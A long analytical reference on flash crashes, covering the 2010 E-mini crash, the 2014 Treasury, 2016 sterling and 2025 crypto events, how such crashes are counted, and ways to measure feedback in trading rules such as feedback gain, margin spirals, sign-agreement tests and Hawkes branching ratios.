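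Sarao was fighting extradition when their draft appeared, according to WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016). He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. Spoofing is illegal whether or not a crash follows, so his plea did not establish how his orders had affected the price.

### A reconstruction from the order book

Aldrich and colleagues tested other explanations of the crash as well as the case against Sarao. They used millisecond records of changes in ten price levels on each side of the E-mini's order book, and matched them with even finer records of SPY orders on Nasdaq and with SPY trades on all public exchanges. Most earlier studies had looked only at completed trades.

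The crash can be compared with 9 August 2011, when the E-mini's exchange handled a record number of messages, such as new orders and cancellations. Markets were under similar stress on both days, and between 2:15 and 3:15 p.m. prices followed a similar path except for the plunge and rebound of 2010. Message traffic was about as heavy, and its largest spike came on the day without a crash. This is evidence that a flood of messages was not enough by itself to cause the crash.

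The researchers conclude that unsettled market conditions, together with the size and method of the mutual fund's sale, are enough to explain the crash. They support this with a simulation in which a large sale produces a similar fall without any news. In the model, the risk of another crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who take standing orders to slower investors who trade on value. But a simulation can show only that a set of conditions is sufficient, and the researchers say theirs is not the only possible explanation.

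They also found that reports of some SPY trades were reaching the public price feed later and later, which earlier investigators had missed. The delay began to grow at about the time the crash started. A program reading the feed would have received old prices mixed with current ones, and might reasonably have stopped trading. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to carry a label identifying them as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards.

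The CFTC and SEC linked the recovery to the exchange's five-second pause. The labels appeared shortly after the pause, so either could have helped to bring buyers back, or the pause may have given the reporting system time to catch up. Trading may also have been too fast for some firms to report on time, which would make the delay a symptom of the crash. Aldrich and colleagues call their observations on the delay "preliminary and tenuous".

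### Evidence that fast traders steady prices

One crash cannot show what high-frequency traders usually do. Brogaard and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, studied many sudden price moves in individual shares. They found that high-frequency traders on average traded against the move, for example by buying while others rushed to sell, and found little evidence that these traders caused such moves.

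When several shares made extreme moves at the same time, however, high-frequency traders took more from the order book than they supplied. This is probably because a firm that buys one falling share can offset some of the risk by selling something similar. If everything is falling, each purchase adds to the same loss and brings the firm closer to its overall limit. Nearly the whole market fell together on 6 May, so the average finding is weak evidence of how these traders behaved that afternoon.

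Another limitation is that studies of this kind rely on records from Nasdaq's own exchanges, which by late 2010 handled only about a third of trading in Nasdaq-listed shares, as Kirilenko and colleagues point out. A firm that was buying on those exchanges could have been selling more elsewhere. The E-mini records cover one contract on a few days, but they include every account that traded it.

### What fits together and what remains open

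Most of these findings can be true together. A large sale could have exceeded what intermediaries were willing to hold. Fast traders could then have resold their contracts, and arbitrage could have spread the fall to SPY before failing. Market makers could have withdrawn for several reasons at once. Fast traders could also have dampened most price moves in individual stocks and still deepened this crash.

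The real disagreements are about which conditions were necessary. The table lists records that could help to settle them.

| Open question | Records needed | Result that would point to a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did Sarao's offers drive buyers away? | Every order and cancellation, with the account behind it | Market makers cancelled bids soon after his offers changed, even when the price had not moved |
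| Did market makers fear informed sellers? | The same records, with each firm's holdings and limits | Firms with plenty of unused capacity withdrew as well |
| Did late SPY reports cause firms to withdraw? | The price feeds each firm used | Firms relying on the public feed withdrew before those with direct feeds |
| Did arbitrage fail before the steepest fall? | Arbitrageurs' orders in both markets, on matched clocks | Arbitrageurs stopped trading first, and prices dropped sharply afterwards |

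Neither of the two most detailed studies had all the records needed to answer even the first question. Kirilenko and colleagues could identify accounts but could not see orders that never traded, while Aldrich and colleagues could see the order book but not who had placed the orders. More complete records exist, and another researcher has applied the Kirilenko team's trader classes to order-level data. But the CFTC shut off academic access to the relevant data after the team's first results appeared, according to the 2014 revision of the Kirilenko paper. The team could then no longer estimate how much fast traders' habits cost market makers. That estimate would have helped to show whether those habits discouraged market makers from staying.

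It is even harder to determine whether the crash would have happened without the mutual fund's sale. Even perfect records contain only what traders did while the fund's program was selling. To estimate what they would have done otherwise, investigators would need the traders' programs, each firm's limits, and some way to account for the people who decided that afternoon whether to switch their systems back on.

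## Choosing stress scenarios from later crashes

Testing a trading system requires market conditions that have caused trouble before, recorded in enough detail to simulate, and some idea of how often they occur. It doesn't require settling what caused the 2010 crash. Three later events are well documented and differ from 2010 and from each other: US Treasury bonds on 15 October 2014, the British pound on 7 October 2016, and crypto futures on 10 October 2025.

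### Treasury bonds, 15 October 2014

A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding the bond until it is repaid. The yield falls when the bond's price rises. Traders measure yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. At 8:30 a.m. New York time on October 15, 2014, the US government published slightly weak retail sales figures, and the yield on the ten-year Treasury fell 11 basis points in 25 minutes. A surprise of that size would normally move the yield by about two basis points, according to *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), by staff of the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC.

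The steepest move came about an hour later, without any news. Between 9:33 and 9:39 the yield fell from 2.02% to 1.86%, and by 9:45 it was back at 1.99%. The fall in yield raised the bond's price by only about 1.4%, but that was extraordinary for this market. The yield's range for the day was 37 basis points, which it had exceeded only three times since 1998, each time after major policy news.

The investigators found no single order that could explain the move. Near the start, two market orders bought 3,000 and 2,100 futures contracts, sizes that this market regularly handled. But after these and similar trades, new offers did not fully replace those the buyers had taken. From 9:30 to 9:45, depth in the ten-year bond was about 20% of its average for that time of day.

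Principal trading firms, which trade their own money almost entirely through computer programs, did 73.5% of the trading in the ten-year bond while the price was rising. They kept the gap between bid and ask small but offered smaller quantities. Some of their algorithms continued to sell to buyers, while others bought aggressively and mostly added to positions they already had. Bank dealers widened the gap between their bid and ask prices, and at times offered almost no bonds for sale. A simulation with a single type of "fast trader" would therefore miss an important part of this event.

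### Sterling, 7 October 2016

The pound crashed just after midnight in London, when few people trade it, on a day when parts of Asia had bank holidays. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization of central banks, reconstructed the fall almost second by second in *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017). In the first eight seconds, heavy selling took the pound from $1.26 to just under $1.25, but the gap between bid and ask hardly changed. Bids then began to run out, and after 31 seconds the price was $1.20 and several trading platforms had none left. Seven seconds later, somebody sold pounds at $1.1491, almost 9% below the starting price. By 00:20 the pound had regained about three-quarters of the loss.

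News reports at the time put the fall at about 6%, but its exact size is uncertain because currency trading has no central exchange or agreed method for determining the day's low, and traders later cancelled or repriced some of the most extreme deals. The trigger is also uncertain. The *Financial Times* article about Brexit that early commentators blamed appeared ten seconds after the fall began and contained nothing new.

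There is better evidence about what made the fall worse. Banks had sold currency options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell pounds at a set price. Banks hedge the risk from these options by trading pounds as the exchange rate changes, and that night this meant selling more as the price dropped. Data from 12 banks suggest that this hedging and client orders such as stop-losses could have required about £3.5 billion of sales between the highest and lowest price. Trading on the two main venues during those ten minutes came to only a little over £2 billion, so the banks probably didn't make all of these sales. But the potential selling leveled off near the price where the pound stopped falling, which fits with the idea that hedging drove much of the fall.

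During the sterling flash crash, some market makers' programs kept quoting at worse prices, and others shut down for two to 30 minutes. Many needed a manager's approval to restart. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also found, in *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, that banks and other dealers amplified the fall by leaving the market. Some programs relied on prices from CME's futures exchange, which halted trading several times during the crash, so a test based on this event should cut off a price feed partway through.

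The time of day also mattered. Bank of England staff estimated that when the price range within a minute grows by ten pips (a pip is $0.0001), the gap between bid and ask widens by 0.3 pips during the day and 2 pips at night. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a tester should not use daytime data to predict how an overnight market will respond to a shock.

### Crypto futures, 10 October 2025

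Most crypto derivatives trading is in perpetual futures, which never expire and which traders can hold with a small deposit. In an example based on *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a trader puts down $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position. If the price falls 10%, the deposit is gone. To avoid being left with the loss, the exchange closes the position before this happens, in a forced liquidation. If it can't find enough buyers, a backstop, typically a fund run by the exchange, takes over the position. As a last resort, the exchange closes the positions of traders on the winning side, which is called auto-deleveraging.

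An unexpected announcement of American tariffs on Chinese imports triggered the October 2025 crash. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, according to FTI Consulting figures cited in *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). The same source gives Bitcoin's fall as 18%, measured from its all-time high, so the fall after the announcement was at most 18%.

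It is tempting to explain such an event as a chain reaction of forced sales. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, tested this on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every forced trade. About 88% of the forced selling came within 30 minutes of the end of the steepest hour's fall. But each dollar of forced selling led to only about 10 to 20 cents more. Even at 20 cents, all the later rounds together add just 25% to the original selling:

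1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

Garcia Seuma attributes the severity of these crashes mainly to the size of the first shock, the number of leveraged positions exposed to it and the withdrawal of buyers. This is good evidence against a runaway chain reaction on Hyperliquid, but Hyperliquid's backstop absorbed 63% of the forced selling outside the order book, where it could not push the price down directly. An exchange that had sold everything through its order book might have had a much stronger chain reaction.

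Auto-deleveraging creates another problem for automated traders. According to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), Hyperliquid used it to close about $2.05 billion of positions on 10 October, in three waves between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC. The first wave mainly affected smaller coins, and the third mainly affected large ones such as Bitcoin and Ether. News reports cited in *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) describe similar closures on other major exchanges, including Binance.

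Suppose a market maker owns $1 million of Bitcoin and has sold $1 million of Bitcoin futures to offset the risk. If the price drops, the futures make money, so the exchange may close them. The market maker then bears the full risk of any further fall without having sent an order. A test in which only the system's own orders can change its holdings would not include this case.

Profits in a simulated crash can also be misleading. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* compares two strategies that use the same predictions, one trading with market orders and the other posting bids and offers. Their results tended to rise and fall together in ordinary markets but moved in opposite directions in the October crash. For a small coin called ROSE, the market-order strategy had an annualized return of about 700%, largely because of that day, while the other made 27%. The tests used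 recorded prices, which could not respond to the strategy's trades, and the market-order test ignored delays. Both limitations could matter a lot in a market with few buyers.

### What differs between the three events

| | Treasuries, 2014 | Sterling, 2016 | Crypto, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None found for the steepest move | None established | Tariff announcement |
| Speed | 6 minutes | 38 seconds | Most forced selling within 30 minutes on Hyperliquid |
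| Largest move | Price up about 1.4% | Down almost 9% | Bitcoin down at most 18% |
| Recovery | About four-fifths in 5 minutes | About three-quarters in 12 minutes | Partly a response to news, so test with and without a rebound |
| Automated traders | Smaller quotes; some bought as the price rose | Worse quotes or shutdowns; some hedging may have been automatic | Exchanges' programs closed borrowed positions and some winning ones |

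The 2010 crash suggests limiting the size of a single order, but such a limit would probably have made little difference in 2014, when no single order stood out. The 2014 Treasury event also shows that testers should include sudden price rises, which can be just as dangerous as falls for a system that has sold borrowed assets. In 2016 the main danger was that many banks had to sell at the same prices, at an hour when few traders were around to buy. In 2025 traders could lose positions they did not intend to close.

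### How often flash crashes happen

Published counts vary enormously because researchers define flash crashes differently. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, found 148 in 37 large French shares in 2013, or four per share. Their method looks for prices that move steadily in one direction, using a statistic that compares the recent trend with the usual size of price changes:

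T = √(h ÷ K) × (trend ÷ volatility)

Here h sets the length of the recent period, in which the latest trades get the most weight, and K is a constant that depends on how quickly the weights decline. A price fall counts as a crash when T drops below about −4.9, which would be very unlikely in a market without a strong trend. With the chosen settings, the method is best at finding crashes that develop over about ten minutes.

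Brogaard and colleagues, in their study of extreme price moves, instead select the largest 0.1% of all ten-second price changes in each share. This largely fixes the number of events in advance. An 8.5-hour trading day in Paris contains 3,060 ten-second periods, so the rule would select an average of about three per share per day, even in a calm year. The two methods also find mostly different events. On 25 June 2013, shares in the engineering company Technip fell 2.35% in 15 minutes, but no ten-second change during the fall was unusually large, so only the first method detects this crash. A count based on trading halts would have missed all 148 French crashes, because none of them triggered a halt.

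The minimum size matters just as much. The table below shows how many of the 148 crashes would remain if only larger ones counted, based on the distribution of falls reported by Bellia and colleagues.

| Smallest fall that counts | Crashes in 2013 | Average per share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37% | 148 | 4.0 |
| 0.62% | About 133 | 3.6 |
| 1.11% | About 74 | 2.0 |
| 2.42% | About 15 | 0.4 |
| 5.18% | 1 | 0.03 |

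Raising the minimum move from 0.37% to 2.42% cuts the count of crashes by 90% in the same data. But a high minimum does not suit every market. A 3% minimum would exclude the 2014 Treasury event, even though it was one of the most unusual moves in that market's recent history.

A definition of a flash crash must also specify how much of the fall has to reverse. In the French crashes that hit one share at a time, the share regained on average only about a quarter of its loss during the recovery period, which was three times as long as the fall. Many of these crashes would not count if most of the loss had to reverse. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, found 66 occasions from June 2020 to December 2024 when Bitcoin futures fell by more than 3% within five minutes. Only 43 of these falls reversed by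 at least half, so requiring a reversal of that size reduces the rate from 1.2 a month to 0.8.

Crashes also cluster. Of the 148 French crashes, 27 happened on two occasions, when 14 and then 13 shares fell together. When a single share crashed, high-frequency market makers at investment banks bought on average and lost about €2,800. Bellia and colleagues estimate that the exchange's reward for absorbing all the selling would have been only €28. When many shares crashed together, these market makers sold. A simulated market maker that always buys during a fall would therefore make the worst crashes look too mild.

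A system that trades all 37 shares would face 148 crashes a year, or almost three a week, so small crashes belong in its routine tests. Market-wide events are too rare and varied for a reliable estimate of their frequency, so seeming unlikely is not a good reason to leave one out.

### What a list of past crashes leaves out

In December 2014, a tester could have built scenarios from the 2010 crash, in which the E-mini fell about 9%, and the recent Treasury event. A few weeks later, the Swiss National Bank stopped limiting the franc's rise against the euro, and the franc rose about 41% in 20 minutes. Even a scenario twice as severe as the 2010 crash would have been far too mild. Past crashes are still useful. Several firms told BIS that lessons from the franc helped them in the 2016 sterling crash, when no systemically important bank appears to have had a large loss.

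In a flash crash, by definition, the price also recovers. A program that borrows heavily to buy after every sharp fall could therefore pass every test based on flash crashes, then go bankrupt the first time a price stays down. In the Bitcoin data, the price did not regain half of its loss after 23 of the 66 sharp falls, about a third. Every scenario should therefore have a version without a rebound.

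*Where does the criticality live?* (2026) compares seven crypto crashes between 2022 and 2025 and finds that the warning signs differed from crash to crash. A system that learns to stop trading when it detects the signs that preceded one crash may get no warning of the next, so its test should include crashes that begin without those signs.

A tester can cover more possibilities by varying the conditions separately. Depth could start at its normal level, at a fifth of normal as in 2014, or close to zero as in 2016. The fall could take 30 seconds, five minutes or half an hour. A system that checks its losses once a minute might cope with the slowest fall, but the pound lost almost 9% in less than a minute. The number of traders using the same rule could be one, ten or 100, and the price could recover fully, halfway or not at all. Three values for each of the four conditions give 81 scenarios,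 including combinations that have never occurred.

The number of traders who will react alike is the hardest of these to estimate. The sterling trading records do not identify the traders, and Binance no longer publishes records of individual forced liquidations. A tester can instead keep adding traders until the system fails, then ask whether that many could plausibly be using the same rule.

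## Measuring whether a trading rule feeds on its own price moves

A selling rule's feedback gain is how much further its selling pushes the price down for each dollar the price has already fallen. It equals the number of shares the rule sells per dollar of decline multiplied by the price drop that each share sold causes.

### The feedback gain

In symbols,

g = λ × q

where λ is the price impact in dollars per share sold, and q is the number of shares the rule sells per dollar of price fall. Suppose an outside sale pushes the price down by D. The rule sells q × D shares, which lowers the price by another λ × q × D, or gD. It then reacts to that further fall, which lowers the price by g²D, and so on:

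total fall = D + gD + g²D + g³D + … = D ÷ (1 − g), if g is below 1

Multiplying the whole sum by g gives the same series without its first term, so the sum minus g times the sum equals D, and the sum is D/(1 − g). If g is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, so the series has no finite total.

In a hypothetical example, a rule sells 2,000 shares for every dollar the price falls. In a calm market, each 1,000 shares sold lowers the price by 20 cents. The table shows what happens after an outside sale pushes the price down by $1.

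| | Calm market | Impact doubled | Impact 2.5 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price fall per 1,000 shares sold | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| Feedback gain | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Fall from the outside sale | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Added in round 1 | $0.40 | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| Added in round 2 | $0.16 | $0.64 | $1.00 |
| Added in round 3 | $0.06 | $0.51 | $1.00 |
| Total fall | $1.67 | $5.00 | No limit |

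Doubling the impact triples the total fall, from 1.67 times the shock to five times. It also prolongs the fall, which is 95% complete after three rounds of the rule's selling in the calm market, compared with 13 rounds when the impact is doubled.

In practice, "no limit" means until the rule has nothing left to sell. If it holds 20,000 shares and each 1,000 sold lowers the price by 50 cents, its own sales can add at most $10 to the fall. The formula also assumes that the price doesn't recover between rounds. New bids that arrive between rounds reduce the gain, so a rule that reacts within milliseconds is more dangerous than one that sells the same quantity an hour later.

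### Why a calm-market test passes

A rule with a gain of 0.025 at normal depth adds less than 3% to any fall, too little to distinguish from ordinary price movements. In the order book at the start of this reference, cutting depth to a tenth made a 2,000-share sale move the price 40 times as far, which would raise the same rule's gain to 1. A test on recorded prices is even less informative, because the rule's trades can't move those prices, so every rule has a gain of zero.

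The gain depends on how many shares the rule sells when the price falls and how far those sales move the price. A tester can measure the two separately. The first doesn't require a market, because the tester can feed the system artificial price falls of various sizes and speeds and count the shares it tries to sell. For the second, the tester can take order books recorded under stress and calculate how far orders of that size would have moved the price. Dividing 1 by the gain gives the rule's margin of safety, which is the multiple by which price impact could grow before the gain reaches 1. That multiple is 2.5 for a gain of 0.4 and 40 for a gain of 0.025.

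Estimating price impact from a firm's own past trades is less reliable. A rule that sells into falls trades mostly when the price is dropping for other reasons, so its trades will seem to have moved the price more than they did. The firm could skip or delay a random selection of small orders and compare the price moves that follow with those after the small orders it placed as usual.

Few people have measured anything like a gain in a real market. Garcia Seuma's estimate for forced sales on Hyperliquid comes closest. It corresponds to a combined gain of 0.1 to 0.2 for all the forced sellers, with most of their sales kept out of the order book.

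### What raises the gain under stress

Market makers raise the price impact when they withdraw their bids. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CrashGym*, a simulated market for testing language-model agents, write this withdrawal as a formula:

depth = normal depth × the larger of 0.25 and (1 − β × stress ÷ κ)

Stress is how far the price is below its pre-shock level, plus the size of the latest price change, both in half-ticks. β sets how strongly the market maker withdraws, and κ sets how much stress is needed to cause the withdrawal. With β at 1 and κ at 40, both within the researchers' ranges, a price ten ticks down after a five-tick move has a stress of 30, and depth falls to a quarter of normal. If impact rises in proportion, a rule's gain increases from 0.4 to 1.6. Ten ticks is only 0.1% of the price in this simulation. The researchers chose these numbers rather than measuring them,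 but real withdrawals can be just as large. Depth in the ten-year Treasury bond fell to about 20% of its average during the 2014 flash event, which would be enough to raise any gain above 0.2 past 1.

A market maker who buys as the price falls has a negative gain, because the purchases push the price back up. Suppose sellers have a combined gain of 0.6 and market makers contribute −0.2. The total is 0.4, so a $1 shock becomes a $1.67 fall. Once the market makers reach their inventory limits and stop buying, the total rises to 0.6 and the fall to $2.50. If they then start to sell what they bought, as the fast traders did on 6 May 2010, their contribution may become +0.2, which would raise the total to 0.8 and the fall to $5.

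A stop-loss has no effect until the price reaches its trigger, so a test with small shocks will find a gain of zero. Whether one stop-loss sets off the next depends on how closely the triggers are spaced. Suppose investors have placed stop-losses for 2,000 shares at every 50-cent step below the current price. If selling 1,000 shares lowers the price by 20 cents, the sales at each step lower it by 40 cents, which is not enough to reach the next trigger. If the impact rises to 30 cents, the sales at each step lower the price by 60 cents and set off the next stop-losses. The gain formula gives the same answer. The investors sell 4,000 shares for each dollar the price falls, so the gain is 0.8 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

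Gains also add up across traders. Fifty firms that run the same rule, each with a gain of 0.02, have a combined gain of 1, although each firm would find that its own rule adds only 2% to a fall. How much damage a system does therefore depends on who else is reacting. Its amplification factor, the deepest fall with the system present divided by the deepest fall without it, is

amplification factor = (1 − gain of others) ÷ (1 − gain of others − gain of the system)

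The table applies this to a system with a gain of 0.1 and an outside shock of $1.

| Combined gain of all other traders | Fall without the system | Fall with the system | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (most buy as the price falls) | $0.67 | $0.71 | 1.07 |
| 0 | $1.00 | $1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.6 | $2.50 | $3.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.85 | $6.67 | $20.00 | 3.00 |

The system is the same in every row. A firm can measure its own gain in a laboratory but can only guess at everyone else's.

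### Margin calls and the liquidity spiral

Traders who borrow to buy must pay part of the price, called the margin, with their own money. When the price falls, they lose that money first, and they may have to sell to stay within the lender's limit. In *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009), Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen show how these sales can turn a modest loss into a collapse in market depth through two loops, a loss spiral and a margin spiral.

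The loss spiral can happen without any change in the lender's terms. Suppose a fund holds $10 million of shares, $2 million of which it bought with its own money, and the lender requires a margin of 20%. If the price falls by 1%, the fund has $1.9 million of its own money left, which supports a position of $9.5 million. Its shares are now worth $9.9 million, so it must sell $400,000 of them. If each $1 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, this sale lowers it by 0.4% and causes the fund another loss. The gain, which is the second price fall divided by the first, is therefore 0.4.

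In the margin spiral, the lender responds to the fall by raising the margin to 25%. The fund's $1.9 million then supports only $7.6 million of shares, so it must sell $2.3 million. That lowers the price by a further 2.3%, more than twice the original fall. A lender who can't tell a temporary shortage of buyers from a real loss of value understandably asks for more protection when the price falls and becomes more volatile. If the lender knew that the price was only temporarily low, it could leave the margin alone or even reduce it.

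The traders who run short of money in this model are also the ones who normally buy from anyone in a hurry to sell. The spiral therefore raises both parts of the gain, because these traders have to sell more and there are fewer buyers to sell to. Because the same traders are active in many markets, depth can disappear in several at once.

How well this spiral describes a flash crash depends on how fast lenders act. When people decide on margins and give borrowers hours to find the money, the spiral is too slow to explain a fall that lasts a few minutes. On crypto exchanges, programs check margins continuously and sell at once if they fall short. Lu and colleagues simulate this kind of forced seller, which must sell a set fraction of its holding at every step while its own funds are below a threshold of 3% to 7% of the position's value.

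### Two markets with the same volatility

A supervisor outside the firm can't inspect the trading rule, so they have to look for feedback in market data. The usual figures, such as volatility and turnover, may not reveal it. Aldridge (2026) proves this for a simplified market in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*.

The market is a pool of two assets that trades with anybody at a price set by a formula, an arrangement common in crypto. If the pool holds x of one asset and y of the other, the price is y ÷ x, and each trade must leave x × y unchanged. Buying with a small amount d of the second asset raises the price by a proportion of about 2d ÷ y. Herd-followers buy one unit after a price rise and sell one after a fall. Other traders, whom Aldridge calls arbitrageurs, do the opposite. The return in each period is

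r(t) = β × (direction of the last return, +1 or −1) + news(t)

β is the price impact multiplied by the number of herd-followers minus the number of arbitrageurs, so it is positive in a herding market. News is random, equally likely to be good or bad, and has a typical size s. Traders in this model react equally to a small fall and a large one. A fall can therefore last for a long time, but it can't grow faster and faster as it does when the feedback gain is above 1.

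Single-period returns have exactly the same distribution in a market of herd-followers as in an equally large market of arbitrageurs. The previous return was up half the time and down half the time, so β adds to the news in half of all periods and subtracts from it in the other half. Reversing the sign of β only swaps the two halves. Volatility is therefore the same in both markets, as is every other measure based on the size of single returns, including the frequency of large losses. Turnover is also the same, since equal numbers of traders trade one unit each.

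The order of the returns differs greatly between the two markets. If news follows a bell curve and β equals s, a fall follows a fall 84% of the time in the herding market and 16% of the time in the arbitrage market. The average run of falls therefore lasts 1 ÷ (1 − 0.84), or about 6.3 periods, in the herding market and about 1.2 periods in the arbitrage market.

| | Herding market | Arbitrage market |
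|---|---|---|
| **Feedback equal to s; any fall counts as stress** | | |
| Volatility | 1.41 × s | 1.41 × s |
| Periods under stress | 50% | 50% |
| Average stress episode | 6.3 periods | 1.2 periods |
| **Feedback 0.8 × s; only falls larger than s count** | | |
| Volatility | 1.28 × s | 1.28 × s |
| Periods under stress | 23% | 23% |
| Average stress episode | 1.7 periods | 1.04 periods |

The large gap between 6.3 and 1.2 comes from counting every falling period as stress, however small the fall. With a stricter definition and slightly weaker feedback, the gap remains but is much smaller. The proof also compares markets whose feedback is equally strong but opposite in sign. Feedback of either sign makes returns more volatile than news alone would, so a rise in volatility can indicate that feedback has become stronger, but not whether it prolongs falls or cuts them short.

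A herd-follower's own results can be misleading too. In the model, a trader is fully invested, half invested or out of the market, and drops one level after each price fall. It is out after at most two losing periods, so its own losing episodes are short, even though its sales make the market's longer. Aldridge and colleagues also found that agents' own losing episodes were short in a companion experiment with trained agents.

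### The sign-agreement test

Aldridge's test for feedback is very simple. It counts how often a return has the same direction as the one before, and reports herding if this happens more than half the time. For bell-curve news and feedback no larger than s, the test gets the sign of the feedback right with an error rate of at most δ if the number of returns n satisfies

n ≥ 9 × (s ÷ β)² × ln(1 ÷ δ)

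Suppose the feedback is a fifth of the typical size of news, and an error rate of 5% is acceptable. Then n must be at least 9 × 25 × ln 20, which is 675 returns. Collecting that many hourly returns takes four weeks. If the feedback is half as strong, it takes four times as long.

The test is guaranteed to need no more than 675 returns, and a normal approximation suggests that about 105 would be enough in this case. Aldridge also proves that no test can reach this error rate in both kinds of market with fewer than ½ × 25 × ln 5, or about 21 returns. The simple test is optimal in the sense that the number of returns it needs grows with (s ÷ β)², as it does for the best possible test.

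The test classifies every market as either "herding" or "arbitrage", so the two results are equally likely when a market has no feedback. It needs a third category for results close to one half. The test also relies on feedback staying constant while the data are collected. Four weeks of hourly returns could show a harmless average even if the market had strong feedback for five minutes one afternoon.

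### When market makers leave and when they return

Aldridge next lets profit-seeking traders choose whether to trade with the herd, trade against it or stay out. Those who trade close their position one period later and pay a fee. Trading against the herd always loses money on average, because the herd's next orders tend to push the price further in the same direction. Trading with the herd becomes more profitable as more traders do it, because they make trends last longer. As a result, either nearly all of them join or almost none do. In a simulation where the tipping point was about 21% of these traders, the share of learning agents trading with the herd fell to about 1% when it started at 15% and rose to 98% when it started at 40%.

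Somebody must therefore pay traders to take the other side. Market makers earn a spread for this, and in the model they shorten runs of falls from 2.6 periods to 2.0 when no other profit-seekers are present. But they too must close their positions a period later, and they lose money if trends last too long. In Aldridge's numerical example, they all leave when the capital following the herd exceeds 0.51, and the average run of falls rises from 3.0 periods to 3.4. They return only when that capital drops below 0.21.

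The two thresholds differ because each market maker's profit depends on the others trading too. While all of them are absorbing the herd's orders, trends are short enough for each to make a profit. After they have left, trends are longer, and a market maker that came back alone would lose money at a level of herding it could tolerate before. The gap of 0.30 between the thresholds equals the amount of herd trading that the market makers could absorb. If real markets behave like this, removing the program that drove market makers away may not bring them back.

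### Where real markets depart from the model

Aldridge's model departs most seriously from real markets by assuming that each period's news is independent of the last and has the same typical size. In practice, turbulent hours follow turbulent hours, so large falls bunch together even if nobody reacts to prices. Aldridge reports this problem in hourly data on three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. Hours with falls of more than 2% came in runs averaging 1.09 to 1.13 hours, longer than the 1.02 to 1.04 expected by chance. Yet the direction of one hour's return barely helped predict the next hour's, so by the model's own measure there was no net feedback at the hourly scale.

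Long stretches of stress are therefore not proof of herding, though feedback could still occur within seconds or during rare episodes. Aldridge recommends comparing periods with similar volatility to see whether returns keep their direction for longer when more herd-followers are trading.

Other assumptions matter more in a crash. A formula-driven pool always offers a price, whereas an order book can run out of bids. The model fixes price impact in advance, so selling can't drain the market's depth and raise the gain. It also has no outside price to trade against. Arbitrageurs who can buy in the pool and sell elsewhere have a reason to trade against the herd, and the proof that doing so is never profitable would not apply to them. The market makers' thresholds are therefore useful mainly as a prediction to test in real markets. Aldridge checked them by simulating the same model, which can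 confirm the mathematics but can't show whether or where such thresholds exist in a real market.

### Counting aftershocks

Another way to look for feedback is to ask how many price changes are responses to earlier price changes. Seismologists face the same problem with earthquakes and aftershocks, and both fields use a model called a Hawkes process:

rate of events at time t = μ + the sum of φ(t − tᵢ) over all past events

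μ is the rate of events from outside, such as news. tᵢ is the time of a past event, and the function φ describes how much that event raises the current rate and how quickly the effect fades. The total area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of further events that one event triggers directly. An outside event leads to n events, which lead to n² more, so the whole family has 1 + n + n² + …, or 1 ÷ (1 − n), members. At n = 0.75 that is four events, and at n = 0.95 it is 20.

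The branching ratio is calculated from the same series as the feedback gain but measures something different. It counts price changes and, in its basic form, ignores their size and direction, so a price that flickers up and down a thousand times can have a high branching ratio without falling overall. The ratio also covers all traders together, so it can't show what one firm's rule contributed.

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), Filimonov and Sornette fitted the model to E-mini data in windows of 10 to 30 minutes, assuming that an event's influence fades exponentially. The branching ratio rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to between 0.7 and 0.8 after 2007, which they attributed to algorithmic trading. On 6 May 2010, it climbed from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95. On 27 April 2010, when downgrades of Greek and Portuguese debt caused a comparable fall in prices,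 the ratio hardly changed.

That contrast is the best evidence that the ratio can separate a flash crash from a fall caused by news, but it comes from only one example of each. The evidence that the ratio can give early warning is weaker. By 2:30 p.m. on 6 May, the ratio had passed a level that only 5% of readings exceed, but with a new reading every five minutes, an ordinary trading day would have about four readings that high.

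### The dispute over the branching ratio

A year later, in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) analyzed E-mini data for 1998 to 2011 and reached a very different conclusion. They used two-month periods and let each event's influence fade much more slowly, following a power law. The branching ratio stayed close to 1 throughout. On this reading, traders' reactions to earlier price changes account for almost all market activity, and did so before high-frequency trading. Over the years, the reactions only became faster.

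Hardiman and colleagues also explained how the method could have produced the rising trend. They simulated markets in which the ratio was always 1 but reactions became faster from year to year, then analysed 30-minute windows as Filimonov and Sornette had done. The estimated ratio was below 1 and rose steadily. Slow reactions fall outside a 30-minute window, so as reactions speed up, the window captures more of them and the market seems to react more. They reserved judgement on whether the ratio could warn of flash crashes.

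Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that using long periods creates a worse error. If a quiet hour has one price change a minute and a busy hour has 20, price changes will cluster in the busy hour even if none causes another. Someone who fits a single Hawkes process with a constant outside rate to both hours will wrongly conclude from this clustering that price changes trigger one another. In their simulations of this kind, the estimate was near 1 when the true value was 0. When they used the power law, a few unusually long gaps between events also pushed the estimate up. They stood by their own figures of 0.7 to 0.8.

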